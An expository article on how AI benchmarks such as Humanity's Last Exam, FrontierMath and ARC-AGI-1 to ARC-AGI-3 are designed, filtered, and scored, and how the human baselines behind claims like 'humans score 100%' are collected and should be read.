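# Designing AI Benchmarks That People Can Pass and Models May Fail, and Using AI to Write and Grade Them

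## What a human-versus-AI benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Each task or question is called an item. Most benchmarks have an answer key that a program or a person uses to mark the responses. The systems tested are now mostly large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and reply in text. Some benchmark makers also give the items to people, whose measured performance is the human baseline that models are compared with.

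*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 2,500 academic questions, has most of these parts. Contributors had to supply an answer and a written solution with every question. About a quarter of the items are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short, exact answer. In one ecology item, the test-taker must give the number of paired tendons that a small bone in hummingbirds supports. Only the number in the key earns the mark.

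Benchmarks lose their value over time as they become saturated, meaning that top systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. By early 2025, the best models correctly answered more than 90% of the questions in MMLU, an older multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, leaving little room for scores to show which model was better.

Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close imitations of them, in a model's training data. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe the usual case, in which the solution is already in the literature and the model reproduces it instead of deriving it. A model that can search the web may also find answers during the test. Search engines have indexed copies of Humanity's Last Exam, and Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that this may inflate the scores of systems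 that do not filter their searches.

### Tests that are hard for everyone and tests that are easy for people

There are two ways to find items that models fail. The more obvious one is to make the items very hard. For Humanity's Last Exam, nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions at the edge of their fields. The organisers tested each question on several leading models before any human reviewed it, and rejected those the models could answer. Of more than 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 questions reached the reviewers. The first models tested on the finished exam scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are low partly because of the filter.

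FrontierMath applies the same idea to mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, runs it with funding from OpenAI. According to *First Proof* (2026), it consists of several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours to days. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which includes a contributor's account of the work, explains that the set could be this large because every answer had to be one exact number of at least about 20 digits, however abstract the question, so nobody would have to check a proof.

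Ordinary people are not a useful baseline for such a test. The same account includes a sample problem that most mathematicians outside number theory could not even read. A low score is therefore little help in comparing models with people, since nearly all people would do worse. A high score is more informative. Phan and colleagues hold that high accuracy on their exam would demonstrate expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own.

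Models have since improved greatly on these tests. The first result on FrontierMath was about 2%. Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, scored 87% on the benchmark's three lower tiers and 88% on the hardest one, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The same model led on Humanity's Last Exam with 55.5% in August 2026, in independent tests by Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI has moved on to problems that no mathematician had solved, so the human baseline is zero by construction. The benchmark that Adamczewski and Bloom describe consists of 68 open questions from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the best of five models solved 3% of them.

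The other way is to look for items that people find easy. The best-known example is the ARC-AGI series, maintained by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI with the breadth of human ability. The foundation's technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the tasks as "hard for AI systems, yet easy for humans". The second version of ARC-AGI kept a puzzle only if at least two members of the public had solved it, whereas Humanity's Last Exam kept a question only if models failed it.

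A model's failure is more informative on a test of this kind. If untrained people can solve an item that requires no specialist knowledge, a model that fails it lacks something they have. Success is harder to interpret because a model may reach the right answer in a way no person would, such as by searching through thousands of candidate solutions.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The ARC-AGI series grew out of a theory of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) separates intelligence from skill, which is how well a system does a particular task. A system may be skilled because it is intelligent, because programmers built in knowledge, or because it had an enormous amount of practice, and its score on the task doesn't distinguish these causes. Chess and Go are the standard examples. Researchers once assumed that playing them well required general intelligence,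 but machines that can do almost nothing else now play both games better than any person.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. The definition accounts for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience) and how far the tasks differ from anything it had met before (the generalisation difficulty). Schematically, each task contributes the skill reached, multiplied by the generalisation difficulty and divided by the sum of priors and experience. Suppose two systems with the same initial knowledge become equally good at an unfamiliar board game, one after ten matches and the other after ten million. The first is far more intelligent on this definition, although a tournament between them would not reveal the difference. ARC Prize applies the same idea when it defines AGI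 as a system that learns as efficiently as people do.

A test of intelligence in this sense has to control for priors and experience, and most features of the ARC-AGI puzzles follow from that. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practice on earlier puzzles should help little. Each comes with only a handful of examples, which limits experience. The puzzles also draw only on what psychologists call Core Knowledge, a small set of abilities that people are born with or develop very early: the sense that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, simple counting, and basic geometry. They exclude language, facts about the world and cultural symbols. A language model has been trained on far more text than any person has read, but very little of that text should help it solve the puzzles.

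Core Knowledge is less clearly defined than Chollet's list suggests. Pfister and Jud (2025) point out in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* that several puzzles depend on the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, which are not on the list.

### The grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle consists of pairs of grids. Each grid measures at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. One unstated rule turns the input grid of every pair into its output grid. The solver sees typically two to five complete pairs, then a new input without its output.

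In one of Chollet's original puzzles, the input shows a red object and a blue object with a gap between them. In the output, the red object has moved towards the blue one until they touch. No text explains the change. The solver has to see patches of coloured cells as objects, notice that only the red one moves and that it keeps its shape, and work out what makes it stop. "Move three cells to the right" might fit one example but fail on another, whereas "move until contact" fits them all. The solver then fills in the missing output cell by cell. One wrong cell fails the attempt, though the rules allow a second.

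For years machines made slow progress on such puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that the best scores were still around 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold since 2020. At the end of 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 88% using a great deal of computing power. By then the test had also proved vulnerable to brute force. Entrants in the first competition, in 2020, had between them solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly with programs that tried combinations of simple operations until one fitted the examples.

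ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids and ten colours of ARC-AGI-1, but its puzzles have several rules that interact. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In another, coloured rectangles with holes in them show which colour to give any shape with the same number of holes. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people need about 300 seconds per puzzle, against about 30 for ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues give a lower average for ARC-AGI-2, 2.7 minutes, which is still several times the ARC-AGI-1 figure. The effect on models was much larger. A released version of o3 that scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

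That gap did not last either. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of the series by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), lists a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. It also gives human results that qualify the word "easy". The average crowd worker in one study solved 77% of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and the average tester scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2. When the foundation reports that people can solve 100% of a version, it means that each puzzle was solved by some people, not that a typical person solves them all.

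Critics doubt that the puzzles measure anything as broad as Chollet's definition. Pfister and Jud object that the puzzles all share a structure in which the solver picks from a small, finite stock of operations and can test any candidate rule on the example pairs before submitting an answer. Massive trial and error works under those conditions, but few problems outside mathematics allow it. A doctor, for example, cannot try every treatment on a patient before choosing one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related concern that the benchmark may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. *PotARCin* (2026) examines the narrower question of whether a model that produces the right grid has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse on closely related problems. These objections do not undermine the evidence from failure, because a model that scored 3% where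 the average tester scored 60% was missing something the testers had, even if critics disagree about what to call it.

### From puzzles to environments

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with environments, small games of several levels on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, sees what changes, and acts again. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to explore to learn how the environment works, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. This answers part of Pfister and Jud's objection, because there are no example pairs on which to test a rule without penalty, and every experiment counts as an action. However, reasoning between actions isn't counted, so a model can still search at length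 before each move. At launch the best of four leading models scored 0.5%, although at least two of the ten people who tried each environment had completed it without having seen it before. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% in one of the two official test setups.

Anyone building such a test now has to decide how to write items on which human performance is still a meaningful standard, and who should grade answers that no simple key covers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of the levels. Grading is harder for some tasks than others. A program can compare two grids or detect that a player has won, but a proof or an essay can be right in many forms. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own unpublished research, thirty expert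 referees reviewed 39 submissions, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that this work has to be repeated for every new system. Even the short answers in Humanity's Last Exam needed some judgment, because a model might write a decimal where the key had a fraction. Phan and colleagues used another language model to decide whether the two matched.

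## Writing tasks that people can solve and models may not

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to test four abilities that a player needs in an unfamiliar setting. Exploration means acting to gain information. Modelling means turning observations into rules that predict what happens next. Goal-setting means working out what to aim for when nobody has named an objective. Planning and execution means finding a series of actions that leads to the goal, and changing course when something unexpected happens. The grid puzzles in earlier versions mostly tested modelling, because the solver received all the information at the start and always knew the task was to fill in a grid.

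A player needs all four in ls20, one of the first environments the foundation published. The player moves around a map and must put a symbol through several transformations before bringing it to a matching object. A newcomer knows none of this and has to press keys to find out what moves, notice what changes the symbol, and guess that it must match the object before planning a route.

### What the player sees and can do

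Each cell of the 64-by-64 grid has one of 16 colours. A frame is one state of the grid, and an action sometimes produces several frames in a row, for example to show an object sliding across the screen. There are seven possible actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Most environments use only some of them. The interface shows which actions are available but, according to ARC Prize's developer documentation, not which of the 4,096 cells respond to a click.

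Nothing changes between actions, so a player can think for as long as necessary. The designers chose turns over real time to test reasoning, not perception or reflexes. People and models are told only that they are playing a game, which actions they can take, and that they should try to win. A level ends when the player meets its win condition, and each environment has at least six levels.

The environments are also deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. ARC Prize acknowledges that fixed mechanics and fixed goals leave out much of the real world's complexity. But they allow a program to check an environment thoroughly before anyone plays it.

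### The design rules

The foundation had to set up a small game studio to produce the environments. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that it hired eleven developers. Each environment began as a half-page description, which the whole team criticised. The developer then built a prototype for colleagues to play. Finally, people who had never seen the environment tried to beat it, and if they couldn't, the developer had to rework it.

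The developers followed a set of rules, most of which remove a way to succeed or fail that is unrelated to the four abilities. The first rule limits the environments to Core Knowledge, as in the earlier puzzles, though here it also covers simple physics such as gravity or bouncing. Designers may not use numbers, letters, recognisable pictures such as flowers or keys, or conventions such as green for "go". A picture of a key would suggest what to do before the player had tried anything, and a language model's training text includes a great deal about keys. The environments have informal titles, but outsiders see only a meaningless four-character code, because a title could reveal the goal.

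An environment should not resemble an existing video game, because a player who recognised the game could use a known strategy and skip the exploration. A resemblance can also mislead a model. Kamradt told Push to Talk that in early tests language models mistook an environment for Battleships or Pac-Man and stuck to that assumption.

The rules also make the first level an easy tutorial. The game has no instructions, so a player who never learned the controls would fail every later level, and the result wouldn't show whether they could plan. Later levels get harder by requiring the player to combine what earlier ones taught. Enlarging a level or hiding a clue would also make it harder, but these changes would mainly test patience and luck, respectively.

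For a similar reason, each environment has several mechanics. If a single mechanic only grew in scale, a player who understood the first level would have little left to learn. The environment tu93, for instance, has a maze, guards and moving patrols. When ARC Prize let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write and run code while playing it, the model first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It later added rules for combat, and then a way to predict where the patrols would be.

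Like the puzzles, the environments had to differ from one another. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test for this based on program length. The designers asked whether one program could solve two environments while being at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate solutions take 200 lines each, or 400 in total, and one 200-line program solves both environments, the second requires nothing that the first did not, and the pair is too similar.

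This test is lenient, since a joint program of 250 lines would pass even though the two solutions had 150 lines in common. If the separate programs are already as short as possible, a program that solves both environments cannot be shorter than the longer of the two, because it also solves each environment alone. That longer program makes up at least half of the total, so the test can only catch pairs that the same program solves without any additions. Real programs are rarely as short as possible, so in practice the test catches somewhat more. It still catches near-duplicates better than looser similarities, which a system trained on thousands of similar environments might exploit.

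### Checking that luck is not enough

Before an environment could advance, ARC Prize ran a random player on it, because a level that can be won by pressing keys at random tests nothing. The first run, of up to 50,000 steps, was a check for trivial wins. In the second, of up to 1,000,000 steps, an environment passed only if the random player won no level after the tutorial. The third, also of 1,000,000 steps, covered all levels and was useful mainly for finding bugs, such as crashes and invalid frames. Developers also replayed recorded wins and losses to confirm that the same actions always led to the same outcome.

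Such long runs require a fast engine. The team started with Unity, a commercial game engine, but found it too heavy and wrote its own in Python, with a target of at least 1,000 frames per second. At that speed, a million steps take about 17 minutes if each step is one frame.

A random run shows only whether that run won. To estimate how likely a win is, the foundation built a graph of the states that a player can reach. A program starts from the opening state of a level, tries each valid action and records the resulting states as points in the graph. If two routes lead to the same state, the program merges them. It marks the winning states and continues until it has covered the level or reached a limit on time or size. A finished graph gives the exact probability that a random player wins. An unfinished graph gives a lower bound, which is the probability of the winning routes found so far,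 and an upper bound, which adds the chance of leaving the explored part.

ARC Prize accepted a level only if random play would win it no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Suppose a level has four keys and any wrong press ends the attempt. If winning takes six correct presses in a row, a random player wins once in 4,096 attempts, so the level is too easy, but a seventh press lowers the rate to once in 16,384, which meets the limit.

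The first level of ls20 does not meet this limit. Its graph is small enough to explore completely, and the probability of a random win is exactly 1 in 355, about 28 times the limit. The graph contains three nearly identical parts because the player has three lives. ARC Prize tolerates this result because its design rules accept that a random player will occasionally win a tutorial level like this one. First levels also count least towards the score.

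These checks did not catch every problem with luck. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, after the release, the foundation found at least one level in which players had to make an early choice without knowing which option was better. Those who chose wrongly could still win, but not in the fewest possible actions. Random play cannot reveal this flaw because it tests whether luck can win a level, not whether luck affects how many actions a good player needs. ARC Prize regards hidden information as a natural part of many environments, and it responded by changing the human baseline rather than its rule about such information.

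### What the 2025 preview taught

The foundation tested the format well before the launch. In July and August 2025 it released three environments, kept three more hidden, and invited developers to build agents, programs that play by themselves. It received 12 entries and tested 8 of them on the hidden environments. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), most people who played the public environments beat them, and some kept practising until they found the shortest solution. The winning agent scored 12.58%.

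The winner, from Tufa Labs, was a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture and preferred those actions. In vc33, an environment that the player controls by clicking, the agent made nearly 350 clicks that had no effect before it learned which cells responded. It completed 18 levels with 255,964 actions, or about 14,000 per level. The runner-up kept a map of the states it had visited and avoided actions that led back to those states or changed nothing.

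ARC Prize classified the four agents that completed the most levels as "smart random". An entry that used a language model completed only five levels but scored 8.04%, while the official runner-up completed thirteen and scored 6.71%. This is probably because the score rewards using fewer actions, and the language-model agent used about a ninth as many as the runner-up.

ARC Prize concluded that some of the designs were vulnerable to brute force and that future ones would have to resist it better. It also made practical changes, including an undo action and a clear display of the available actions.

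The preview exposed a weakness in testing environments with a random player. If 40 of an environment's 4,096 cells respond to a click, a random player gets a response about once every hundred clicks, while an agent that has learned which cells respond gets one every time. A million random clicks therefore explore no more of the environment than about 10,000 clicks by the agent. The checks described in *ARC-AGI-3* still measure success under random play, so protection against this kind of informed search comes largely from the score, which penalises every extra action.

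Later agents took another approach. In the 2026 competition, Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first milestone prize with a small language model that plays by writing and running Python programs. The group then won the whole ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading system, which reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The system tests guesses about the rules with short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. It has no separately learned strategy for exploring.

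The environments and scoring had changed since the preview, so these figures are not directly comparable with 12.58%. Frieder's system does roughly what the designers wanted the environments to require, which the preview's winner had largely avoided doing.

### A test that starts from popular games

Another source of tasks suited to people is games they already play. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) started from the top charts of Apple's App Store in 15 countries and popular independent games on the computer game store Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then judged which of these games a player could reasonably try within a few minutes, had a measurable score, and didn't require special knowledge like that needed for poker. That left 100 games, which the team rebuilt in simplified form with the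 help of a language model.

The games differ considerably from those in ARC-AGI-3. The player receives a description of the game, and many of the games run in real time. Models respond too slowly to play in real time, so the researchers paused the game every second while the model chose its next actions. The collection is meant to resemble existing games, whereas ARC Prize tries to avoid such resemblance. A second group of participants rated the similarity between the mechanics of the simplified versions and the originals at 86 out of 100, compared with 17 for unrelated games.

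Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people, who each played ten games for two minutes apiece. The best of seven models from 2025 averaged 8.5% of the median human score. The models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games. On most of the others they scored 10–30% of the human median, and they beat it on a few casual games. The researchers used a geometric mean, which gives great weight to very low scores, and counted any result below 1% as 1%. A model that scored 25% on two thirds of the games and 1% on the rest would receive about 8.5% by this method, but 17% by an ordinary average.

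Slow reactions probably don't explain much of the gap, because the models' scores on puzzles and turn-based games, which demand little coordination, were close to their overall result. The models did worst on games that required memory, planning or learning how an unfamiliar world works. ARC-AGI-3 targets similar abilities, although the two teams chose their tasks in very different ways.

### Choosing items because models fail them

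How designers choose items can create part of the gap they later measure. Suppose that people and a model can each solve 80% of the items a designer might write, and that their failures are unrelated. Out of 1,000 items, the designer keeps only those that the people solve and the model fails, which is 20% of 80%, or 160 items. The people score 100% on this test and the model scores 0%, although each would score 80% on the full set.

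A second model that is no better than the first, but fails on different items, then scores 80% on the same test. The rise from 0% to 80% looks like enormous progress even though only the pattern of mistakes has changed. Real models share many weaknesses, so the effect is usually smaller, but a test that excludes whatever current models can solve, as Humanity's Last Exam did, will always produce some of it.

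*ARC-AGI-3* describes no step in which developers ran a leading model on a candidate environment and kept the environment because the model failed. An environment had to be new, withstand random play and be solvable by at least two of the people who tried it. Developers could still have selected for model failure. The benchmark's 135 environments could have come from the 414 candidates that testers tried, and the paper states only that candidates with enough human solvers "were considered for inclusion", which leaves room for other criteria.

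The designers knew something about how AI performed. They used the preview partly for "early AI tests to vet our design choices", and on the preview's web page, *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation asked developers to build agents that would help calibrate the difficulty. The foundation also describes the public environments as deliberately easier than the private ones for both AI and people, so it must have had some idea of what AI would find hard. These remarks suggest that AI results influenced the designs in a general way, but they aren't evidence that the foundation removed environments because a model had solved them.

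Selection is much clearer in the benchmark's format. *ARC Prize 2025* describes the foundation's method as a loop in which it revises the benchmark as AI improves. The move from puzzles to environments was one such revision. Kamradt gives an independent reason for the move, which is that static puzzles cannot test abilities such as long-term planning. But the foundation was also looking for something that current models did badly, so part of the new format's difficulty may come from temporary features of those models.

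Eight of eleven people completed the ARC-AGI-3 environment cd82, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past its first level by July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the software around it retained the model's earlier reasoning between actions and compressed long histories. This suggests that the official result for cd82 reflected a limitation of the setup more than an inability to work out the rules.

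ARC Prize found that the leading models tend either to miss the mechanics of an environment or, once they have worked them out, to finish about as efficiently as people. Before the launch, the designers had expected even a model that could solve an environment to need many more actions than a person. This holds for brute-force methods but not for the leading models.

AI GameStore chose its games for popularity and practicality, without requiring that models fail, and still found a very large gap between people and models from 2025. This is some evidence that models were weak at unfamiliar interactive tasks at the time, and that the weakness was not simply a product of ARC Prize's choices. It does not show that the gap was as wide as the scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 suggest, because the two benchmarks calculate their scores differently.

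Filtering on human success also has a selection effect. An ARC-AGI-3 environment went back to its developer if fewer than two testers completed it, even if a model might have solved it. This is reasonable for a test of what people can do and models cannot, but the 100% human solvability rate is therefore a result of how environments were selected, just as the low first scores on Humanity's Last Exam partly were. The benchmark could show that a model needs fewer actions on environments that some people had already completed, but not that it completes environments that people can't.

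## Testing people to set the human baseline

People's scores on a test depend heavily on how researchers run it. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested people under four conditions on 960 questions about images from ten existing benchmarks. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before and after the image or only after it. Average accuracy was 67% in the hardest condition and 81% in the easiest, and on one benchmark the gap was 24 points. Of 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only 6 beat those who read the question first and had unlimited time with the image.

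A baseline can also be hard to reproduce. The published human score on V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, is 99%, but participants in the new study scored only 61% even in the easiest condition. The two tests differed in several ways. One likely reason for the gap is that participants in the new study could not enlarge the images.

Benchmark makers rarely publish enough detail for readers to judge such effects. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind and found that 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues found similar problems in AI evaluation more widely: small or convenience samples, different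 sets of items for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks evaluators to state how many people they tested, what qualifications these people had and how they recruited them. It also asks them to describe the testing conditions and any differences from the models' test. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why.

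### How ARC Prize tested people

ARC Prize collected thousands of plays from website visitors during the 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3. These would have been the cheapest source of human data, but ARC Prize decided not to base scores on them because it wanted to count only first runs, and a visitor might have played anonymously before logging in.

The foundation instead invited people to a testing centre in San Francisco, where it held 90-minute sessions on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. For ARC-AGI-2 it had tested large groups months apart, but with frequent small sessions the developers learned sooner where players got stuck. Participants received $115–140 for attending and $5 for each environment they completed. ARC Prize did not tell them who was running the tests or that the tests were about AI.

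Each participant had one attempt at an environment. They could restart the current level at any time but could not return to a level they had completed. After 20 minutes the staff asked them to finish, and after 30 minutes they had to stop.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, 414 candidate environments and 2,893 attempts. The foundation's article about the human data reports 458 participants, and neither document explains the difference. Both describe the participants as members of the public with varied backgrounds, but neither states how the foundation recruited them. People who can get to a testing centre in San Francisco on a weekday are unlikely to be typical of the world's population, or even of the United States.

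ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to follow exactly the same procedure for people and models, but some differences remain. People had a time limit, while models have a limit on actions. People also played about nine environments in a session, so by the last one they knew that the first level was a tutorial and that later levels would build on it. A model's notes last for only one environment, although it may have learned a great deal about games in training.

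### Who counts as having tried

The payment scheme unintentionally led a few participants to rush through many environments and abandon the harder ones. ARC Prize excluded their sessions because it thought they had misunderstood the incentive. They may have understood it correctly, since participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each success, so they could earn the most by leaving hard environments quickly.

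The same incentive probably affected some of the people whose sessions ARC Prize kept. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes for successful ones. Most people who failed therefore stopped long before the time limit, and some might have succeeded if they had continued.

Other choices make people look better. ARC Prize defined an attempt as a play of more than 30 actions and less than 30 minutes, so a person who gave up after 25 actions does not count as having failed. Taken literally, the definition also excludes anyone who reached the 30-minute cutoff. The 2,893 attempts average about six per participant, compared with nine environments per session. Short plays and excluded sessions may account for much of the difference.

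In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) dealt with a similar problem more openly. They tested online workers on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and 242 of the 946 people who received evaluation puzzles left before finishing. The average success rate was 64%. The researchers calculated that it would be 56% if the workers who left had failed every remaining puzzle, and 69% if they had solved them all. Neither assumption is realistic, but they show how far the dropouts could have changed the result. The same calculation for ARC-AGI-3 would show how much its exclusions matter.

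### What "100% solvable" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarised the launch results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means only that every environment was completed by at least two testers. It is not any one person's score, since a tester would have played only about nine of the 135 environments in a session. The AI figure depends on the number of actions as well as on completion.

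The foundation has published the results of 342 plays of the 25 public environments. Testers completed the environment in 145 of them, or 42%. Excluding lp85, which accounts for 54 of the plays, raises the share only to 45%. All ten testers completed r11l, but only two of 14 completed bp35 and two of 12 completed sp80. In 15 of the 25 environments, fewer than half of the testers finished.

A complete solve is a strict standard, because a player who fails only the last level does not count. Eight of the eleven people who played lf52 completed at least nine of its ten levels, but only four completed the tenth. In ft09, by contrast, four people completed all six levels, and nobody else got past the third.

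The share could be higher or lower in the hidden environments. *ARC-AGI-3* presents the public environments as the easier ones, but the foundation's testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set, the hidden set it uses to test leading models.

### How much the two-person rule proves

Two successes among ten testers are weak evidence that an environment is easy. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the population can complete it, and that the ten testers are a random sample. The chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, and the chance that exactly one does is 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹. The environment passes in every other case, so its probability of passing is

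1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ − 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹.

An environment that half the population can complete passes 99% of the time. One that a fifth can complete passes 62% of the time, and one that a tenth can complete passes 26% of the time.

Developers could revise a rejected environment and submit it again, which makes the rule more lenient. If the revision did not make it easier, an environment that one person in ten can complete would have a 46% chance of passing at least one of two rounds. Adding testers also makes the rule more lenient, since it requires two successes however many people play. With 14 testers, the number who played bp35, such an environment's chance of passing a single round rises from 26% to 42%.

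The rule also makes the environments that pass look easier than they are. Among environments that 10% of people can complete, those that pass will have been completed by an average of 23% of their ten testers, more than twice the true rate. The published plays presumably include those that qualified the environments, so the overall 42% is probably too high. The effect should be small, because 16 of the 25 public environments were each completed by at least five people.

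Two successes are much better evidence that an environment is possible to complete without instructions. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because a player has to win at least six levels, and ARC Prize had checked that random play almost never wins the later ones.

A second study supports this conclusion for the public environments. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recruited people online and asked them to say what they were thinking as they played. Sixty-four people produced 144 complete solves, covering all 25 environments. Participants had up to an hour per environment and were told that detailed commentary mattered more than speed.

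These conditions were more generous than ARC Prize's, but also more selective, because participants first had to beat a practice game within ten minutes. Liu and colleagues analyzed only completed plays, so their data cannot show what share of people would fail.

### Earlier baselines

ARC-AGI-1 had very little official human data. Two people tried its original hidden puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. LeGris and colleagues tested 1,729 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, on the 800 public puzzles. Most workers received five random puzzles, with three attempts at each. On average, they solved 76% of the training puzzles and 64% of the harder evaluation puzzles. The survey by Vahdati and colleagues gives 77% for the evaluation puzzles, which is close to the training figure. For 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one worker found the solution, although only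 about ten or twelve people tried each puzzle.

For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues report that the foundation ran its own tests, with 407 people taking part in 515 sessions. A puzzle advanced if at least two people each solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. About a third of the candidate puzzles had more than one test grid, so at this stage a puzzle could advance before anyone had solved all of it. In the final validation, two testers completed every puzzle in the evaluation sets.

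Chollet and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between participants' performance and their occupation, programming experience or mathematical background. This supports their claim that the puzzles do not require specialist knowledge.

| | ARC-AGI-1 online study | ARC-AGI-2 panel | ARC-AGI-3 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,729 | 407 | 486 or 458 |
| Setting | Online | In person | In person |
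| Basic pay | $10 | $115–150 | $115–140 |
| Bonus | $1 for success on one randomly chosen puzzle and an adequate explanation | $5 per puzzle | $5 per environment |
| Time limit | None per puzzle | 90-minute session | 30 minutes per environment |
| Success rate | 64% of evaluation puzzles | 66% of attempted test grids | 42% of public plays |
| Solvability | 98.8% of puzzles, by at least one person | 100% of puzzles, by at least two people | 100% of environments, by at least two people |

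The studies count success differently, so their success rates do not show that people got worse at these tests. A participant in the ARC-AGI-3 study had to complete at least six levels in a single attempt, whereas the ARC-AGI-2 figure counts individual grids. Even for the same puzzles, the rate depends on the number of attempts. The online workers solved 48% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles on their first attempt, 60% within two and 64% within three.

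### Which people to compare with

ARC Prize emphasizes solvability because of how it thinks about AGI. Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with problems that humans can do and AI cannot. On this view, a benchmark must contain tasks that ordinary people can do, but the average person need not be able to do all of them. Kamradt said that the average person scored 66% on ARC-AGI-2, while the combined answers of five to ten people included a correct answer to every task.

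LeGris and colleagues give another reason to look beyond the average. They distinguish performance (how well people do under particular conditions) from competence (whether they can do the task at all). Higher pay, more time pressure or a broader sample could change average performance. Competence is less sensitive to such details, because a bored or badly paid worker who solves a puzzle still shows that a person can solve it. An unrepresentative sample also matters less, because if two people in San Francisco complete an environment without instructions, it is solvable, even if the success rate is lower elsewhere.

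But solvability does not provide a human score comparable with a model's. Suppose ten people each complete a different random half of 100 environments. About 99 of the environments will meet the two-person rule, so the group scores 99%, although each member scored 50%. A model that completed 70 would outperform every member and still appear far below the human level. ARC Prize bases a model's official result on a single run, whereas the human 100% combines the successes of many people. It would be fairer to compare the model with individuals, or to give it several runs and count an environment as solved if at least two runs succeed.

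In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) prefer to compare an AI system with individual people. They would test the system and a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education under the same conditions, then report the percentage of those adults whom the system outperforms. They are wary of using the best person as the standard because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

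ARC-AGI-3 would need more data for such a comparison. Ten testers per environment are too few to identify the 99th percentile, and different people played different environments, so their totals can't be compared directly.

Romero and colleagues think even a good national sample is too narrow to define "human level". They want to rate test items by the share of the world's population that could solve them. Nobody has tested such a sample, so they use a language model to extrapolate from existing results, including international school tests, taking account of age, education, language and health. They checked the method by predicting the results of a full sample from those of smaller groups within it. This check is useful evidence, but it cannot confirm the estimates for people who have never taken the tests.

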